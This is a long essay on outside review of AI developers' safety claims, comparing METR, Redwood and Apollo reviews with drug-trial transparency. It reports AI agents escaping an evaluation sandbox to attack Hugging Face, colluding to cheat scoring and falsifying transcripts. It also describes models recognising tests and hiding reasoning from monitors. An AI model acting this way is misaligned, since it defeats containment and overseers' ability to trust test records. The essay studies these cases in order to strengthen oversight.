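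The redactions in Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report were small and marked in place. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them justified. The only redactions material to METR's assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended summarizing these details, and the public version now states that Anthropic shared an estimate of the increase in computing power, but doesn't give the figure.

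Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report as intellectual property and the other as public safety. METR accepted all five, with small reservations, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

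In 2025 Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. In 2026 Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. The correction made the model look safer but gave METR less confidence in the other experiments.

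Anthropic had left all of this information out of the reports rather than redacting it, so readers cannot tell from the redactions how much is missing. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included everything it disclosed privately.

Even METR saw mostly what Anthropic chose to show it. In 2025, to check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers. By the time the review appeared, it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the estimates of computing power.

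### A survey of 16 employees

METR's main objection to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report was that Anthropic had not sufficiently examined whether the model could recognise tests of its behaviour and behave better than usual during them. METR and others had also seen some misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, though none of it was severe.

Its other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which "0 of 16 participants" believed that Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with better supporting software, replace an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic's system card showed that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either changed their minds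 or been thinking of a different threshold. Anyone could have found this discrepancy by comparing the two public documents.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions on the survey form, which Anthropic did not publish. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box and Anthropic could have reported the same result, although a 40% chance would hardly support a conclusion that the risk was very low.

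The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The form stated that the survey would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it noted that people may answer differently when speaking directly with their employer.

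One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not give a direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Some of this evidence came from months of public use, so it could not have justified the model's release.

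Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR also objected to this reasoning, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from both 2026 reviews and veto their publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the May review. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. This protects readers better than the old arrangements for drug trials, under which a company could leave a trial unpublished without outsiders knowing it had happened.

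### Redwood's review of a training error

OpenAI gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a draft safety analysis of training runs in which the automated graders scoring a model's work had accidentally been able to see its chain of thought. OpenAI had concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The first draft had left out crucial information, but OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

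OpenAI did not add the total amount of training, which it treats as commercially sensitive and which the review calls the most important fact missing. Even a tiny share of a very large training run could be enough to change how a model writes. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that the model had mentioned harmful aims in 0.1% of those attempts and lost reward each time:

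0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

The review gives this share as 0.00015, which is ten times too high. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, the affected part would be about 150 million tokens. That may still be enough to teach a model to stop mentioning such aims, but the mistake makes the scenario look more worrying than it should. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the figure OpenAI withheld.

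The reviewer also considered how far his verdict depended on trusting OpenAI. The company's conclusion looks very reasonable to a reader who assumes the undisclosed facts support it, but he did not find the published evidence convincing for a reader who suspects selective reporting.

### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing the company's own cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and called the event a "security incident during model evaluation" in the title. It later added dated updates. By mid-August, OpenAI had disclosed in these updates limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

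On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI did not pay for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

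The records showed that about 700 agents (running copies of a model that can use software tools) had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had assumed that only one or two had. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

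The reviewers were also more specific about the agents' purpose. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI attributed the agents' actions to attempts to complete the cybersecurity tests. Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents already had a general method of cheating and were trying to make the scoring system accept it. The two descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Better isolation would contain a model that goes too far in carrying out a task, but it would not stop a model from trying to fake its results.

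The investigators drew on about 1,300 evaluation transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026). Of the transcripts examined, 7% had been falsified, noze reports. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may be able to change the record of its own test, so reviewers also need logs that the model cannot access.

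The volume of material limited what the review could establish. If all three investigators had read for eight hours a day for the six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. OpenAI had also defined the scope of the incident as 7 to 13 July, although the investigators' report lists dates from 26 June. For earlier events, the public depends largely on OpenAI, whose own report disclosed warning signs from weeks before the breach.

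Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but the review did add to what OpenAI published. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' written reasoning, whereas METR's report quotes it.

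The review was not designed to find the cause. METR has said that a full investigation, including tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Whether anyone has overturned a safety conclusion

No outsider in these cases has shown that a developer's main safety conclusion was false.

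| Developer's conclusion | Reviewer | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | METR | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | METR | Agreed | Several weak arguments |
| Risk of Opus 4.6 automating dangerous research is very low | METR | Agreed, because of outside evidence | Inadequate |
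| OpenAI's grading error had little effect | Redwood | Mostly agreed | Depends on trust in OpenAI |
| Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare weapons expertise | *Review of the CB risk determination* | Agreed that this is likely | Too few experts |

METR's verdict on automated research comes closest to overturning a conclusion. Like the 2009 Cochrane finding on Tamiflu and complications, it showed that a claim lacked support without disproving it. The Hugging Face investigation is more like the discovery of a new harm, because it showed that the misbehaviour was more extensive than the public knew. It did not test a published claim that the models were safe.

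Reviewers' agreement with developers is only moderate evidence that the developers are right. In four of the five cases, the conclusion is about an event that is rare or has never happened, so reviewers can examine the argument but cannot count outcomes. A claim of "very low" risk is also hard to refute without a number. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour would be compatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Developers also decide which reports to open to reviewers, as drug companies often decided which trial data to share.

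The clearest reversal so far came from a developer, Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges on these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered the platforms. The company now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

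Anthropic used one of its models to search the exchanges, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. METR had reviewed a different part of the February report, so its agreement gave no assurance about the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

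In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", so the change reflected uncertainty more than a refutation of those arguments.

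Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft of the August report using internal messages and documents. The review included the criticisms that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, and that it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but did not restore the incident. This was not an outside review, and people who cannot see the redacted passage cannot check whether the objection was right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web.

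## Which lessons carry over to AI safety claims

Drug companies and AI developers often hope for opposite results from their tests. An antidepressant trial succeeds when the drug beats placebo, so companies had a reason to leave null results unpublished. When a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a null result is reassuring, so a poor test tends to favour the developer. If the testers give the model too little time, mark correct answers wrong or prompt it badly, its score falls and it looks safer. The closest parallel in medicine is the search for side effects, because trial staff who ask few questions will find few harms. Developers also have a reason to want high scores, because they sell their models on ability, but that incentive is weaker for skills that no customer is supposed to use.

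### Unreported tests and discarded runs

Turner's team could count the missing antidepressant trials because companies had told the FDA about them in advance. AI developers generally have no duty to disclose safety tests in advance, so outsiders cannot calculate what share goes unreported. The evidence of selective reporting is indirect. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which reviewers later applied to the chemical and biological tests of three leading models. They describe developers reporting only how a model performed with its safeguards on, which hides what it could do if someone got around them. They also cite research on companies that tried several variants of a model to get a better benchmark score, but they present this as a possible problem in safety testing, not one already found there.

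Unreported runs could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the developer regards a score below 45 as safe. The model would score that low in about one run in seven. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the model would pass about half the time.

The comparison between Roche's infected subpopulation and METR's discarded test runs is better supported, because in both cases the drug or model being tested influenced which results counted. But METR itself chose to drop the runs, and it published all its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures are evidence that exclusions can greatly change an AI result, not that a developer has concealed any exclusions.

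Refusals raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions about weapons correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 40. Its score is 40% if testers count refusals as failures and 67% if they exclude them. Neither figure shows what the model would score if a determined user got it to answer everything. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to specify which safeguards were active during each test.

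### Grading rules and models that recognise a test

None of the Tamiflu trials defined pneumonia, so the reviewers needed the blank forms to find out what staff had recorded under that name. AI tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct solutions, and the lowest answer available in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was "<50% chance". McCaslin and colleagues add that OpenAI's report on o3 used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI disclosed that it had turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and its aim of making the test harder and more realistic was sensible. But an outsider cannot interpret the new score properly without the new questions and the marking scheme.

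Broken blinding is a looser match. A patient who guesses from the colour of a capsule that he is taking Tamiflu may describe his cough differently, but the drug works the same way in his body. A model that detects a test may change the behaviour that testers want to measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which McCaslin and colleagues mention among their examples of misleading safety claims, are a better comparison. The cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave well under observation without anyone intending it.

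METR raised this possibility about Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it as one of three main limitations of testing only the finished model. It is uncertain how far the problem has distorted published safety results. Full records would help only in part. A transcript may show a model writing that it suspects a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that down. Reviewers would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

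### Different evidence for different readers

The FDA, the EMA and WHO judged Tamiflu from different files. Similarly, METR received a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public one stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

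The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

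This is the clearest AI case so far in which an outsider with access to a fuller record read a developer's claim differently from the public version, though the disagreement is modest. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on a composite of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These data cannot show whether the rate had more than doubled.

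Readers cannot easily check METR's work either. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Doctors who read the Kaiser article on Tamiflu had similar trouble checking its eight unpublished trials, but Roche had paid for that analysis, while METR does not accept payment from developers.

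Even METR's staff worked from different evidence at different times. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older, narrower terms, using only the internal version of the report.

| Readers of the August 2026 risk report | Evidence | Anthropic's control over what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Report with redactions | None |
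| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto the review |
| METR, November | Private version and extensive unpublished data | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Must approve publication |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most AI safety tests have no equivalent of a placebo group. Testers compare a model's score with that of human experts or with a chosen threshold. The exception is the human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary tools such as an internet search, and often assigns participants to the two groups at random. The lessons of the drug cases apply almost directly to these studies, because investigators can switch the primary outcome or drop participants, as in a drug trial.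 For an ordinary benchmark, an outsider has to ask other questions, such as how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model.

AI also moves much faster. The Cochrane reviewers waited four years for Roche's full reports. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's capability index changed hands about every seven weeks, a rate of about 30 times in four years. Even METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. A review that late can't influence the release of those models, but it may still be useful because developers reuse tests and arguments from one model to the next.

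An outsider can, however, repeat an AI test. A new trial to settle whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia would need about 2,600 people in each group. Researchers would need about as many test runs of each of two model versions to detect the same difference in how often they misbehave, but computers might complete those runs in days. The runs would have to cover many different situations, because researchers would learn little about other prompts by repeating one 2,600 times.

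Outsiders also need the same model to repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders reproduce every result, because developers sometimes test private versions or use their own supporting software. A new test also can't recover what happened earlier inside the company. Apollo Research argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Outsiders investigating events like that depend on records as much as the Tamiflu reviewers did.

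### What an AI study report would contain

AI developers have no standard study report like the one drug regulators agreed on in 1995. The drug cases suggest seven parts for such a report. The table below compares them with the summary checklist of STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues.

| Part of an AI study report | Nearest drug document | What STREAM's checklist asks for |
|---|---|---|
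| List of every evaluation run, including abandoned ones | Trial registry | Number of runs for each reported test |
| Plan dated before testing, with outcomes, thresholds and rules for exclusions | Protocol and analysis plan | Results that would disprove the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance |
| Exact model version, safeguards, tools and budget | Description of the drug and dose | Version, safeguards and prompting methods |
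| Questions, grading code and survey forms | Blank case report form | One example question and a description of the grading |
| Excluded runs, with reasons and results counted both ways | List of dropouts and departures from the protocol | Results under alternative testing conditions |
| Transcripts, and logs that the model cannot alter | Patient-level data and completed case report forms | One example response |
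| Accounts of serious incidents during testing | Narratives of deaths and other serious adverse events | Nothing specific |

The list of runs would be the most useful part, because without it outsiders may not notice what is missing. The Tamiflu reviewers did not notice at first that Roche's 3,200 pages were incomplete. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research pointed out gaps in the data during the Hugging Face investigation, and received a more complete set of transcripts only afterwards, on the last of three visits to OpenAI. With a full list, they could have checked the files against it on the first day.

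STREAM improves the published summary but does not create the record behind it. The paper compares STREAM with CONSORT, the checklist for articles on randomised trials, and provides a three-page template that developers can complete quickly. STREAM so far covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though the paper says it should be easy to extend. One of its questions is whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. An honest answer in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 would have mentioned the five employees who first gave less reassuring answers.

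STREAM concerns the quality of reporting rather than of the test itself, so a developer could meet every requirement in the table with questions that are too easy or a budget that is too small. The fuller report would, however, let outsiders see the fault. A dated plan could also hinder testers if they had to stick to it after discovering a better method. They should be free to depart from it as long as they record when and why, which readers of Study 329 and the PACE trial needed to know.

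### Safety cases and audits

A study report would supply evidence for a safety case, which starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, described by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows what the smaller claims can look like. Apollo will assess four:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions
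- strong tests do not provoke such subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

How much confidence these four claims provide depends on whether the safety argument needs all of them or only one, and on whether they could fail together. If each were 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, an argument that needs all four would have a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of holding. If any one were enough to keep the model safe, the chance that all four fail would be 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. But the claims are not independent. A model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning could pass the tests and also avoid detection in use, so one mistaken assumption might defeat several claims at once.

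Writing out the argument lets a reviewer see which evidence matters most. Anthropic had stated what the employee survey was supposed to prove, so METR could explain why it failed to support the company's claim about automated research. But a safety case alone would leave outsiders with conclusions they could not trace back to the data.

Auditors examine the company as well as its individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several AI Assurance Levels, deep and secure access to information, and continuous assurance instead of a single inspection. It also discusses the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors. An audit might have found that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were not running on its feedback platforms, which no test of the model itself would have revealed.

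### What the law lets outsiders see

Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, can use these powers when a company has supplied insufficient information or when a scientific panel warns of systemic risk. Companies that refuse face fines.

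Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), the European Commission may ask for a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may require the company to switch off logging that could track the evaluators. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market while it investigates. When choosing experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

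These powers resemble a drug regulator's more than an outsider's. The appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential, and these rules don't entitle independent researchers to read the file. A company facing a fine can see the documents used against it, though some only through outside lawyers and experts. The AI Office also needs people to examine what it obtains. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice supported a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff.

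The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified outsiders assess their models, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after a reasonable effort. Evaluators should have adequate access, for example to a model's chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They say that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

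American state laws rely more on published summaries. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years. They regularly send a state agency summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, which the public cannot obtain through a records request. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law gives outsiders a right to the underlying test records.

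### The embedded evaluators

By late 2026, the widest access came from developers' voluntary pledges. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in The Indian Express said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

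Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

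Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR's is the third. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run,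 with access to saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the company's monitoring data. METR's access is close to the transcripts and logs in the table above, but it covers only one training run.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge because they do not give employee-level access. The terms he quotes support him, since OpenAI decides which resources each assessment needs. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is still valuable. The Cochrane reviewers could publish Roche's refusals only because they had not signed its confidentiality agreement.

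Evaluators' independence is less certain. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. The European rules would require the Commission to consider such ties before appointing an expert.

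Evaluators who take no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted their Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has less freedom than IQWiG had with reboxetine. The insurers' committee could also act on IQWiG's verdict, but no model's release yet depends on a comparable verdict.

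### Secrecy and tiers of access

Developers' security concerns are more serious than most of Roche's objections. A published set of difficult questions about biological weapons might help someone make one, whereas a Tamiflu study report is of little use to a criminal. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies also fear that evaluators might take their methods to a rival, and have discussed sending employees to observe evaluators or barring evaluators from working for two developers at once.

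Anthropic gave another reason for its redactions to METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is plausible and has no real counterpart in medicine, because publishing a trial does not make a drug more dangerous. But it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders who cannot read the redacted passages cannot tell whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more.

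Much of the record poses no such danger. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses a scheme that sorts the information auditors need into structural, procedural, operational and technical. It rates the security risk of structural information, such as how a company organises its oversight, as low because much of it is public or nearly so. Technical information carries the highest risk, but auditors need it to give any assurance about the model itself. Different readers can therefore see different parts of the record, as they do with some drug data.

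McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave particularly hazardous test details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would then add a statement about what it had seen. This would work for test questions about weapons and their answers. Embedded evaluators could examine training data and model weights on the company's premises.

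Developers could usually publish the list of test runs, the dated plans and the survey forms, describing hazardous entries in general terms. Anthropic could have published the question it asked the 16 employees it surveyed without helping anyone build a weapon or a better model, and readers could then have judged the answers.
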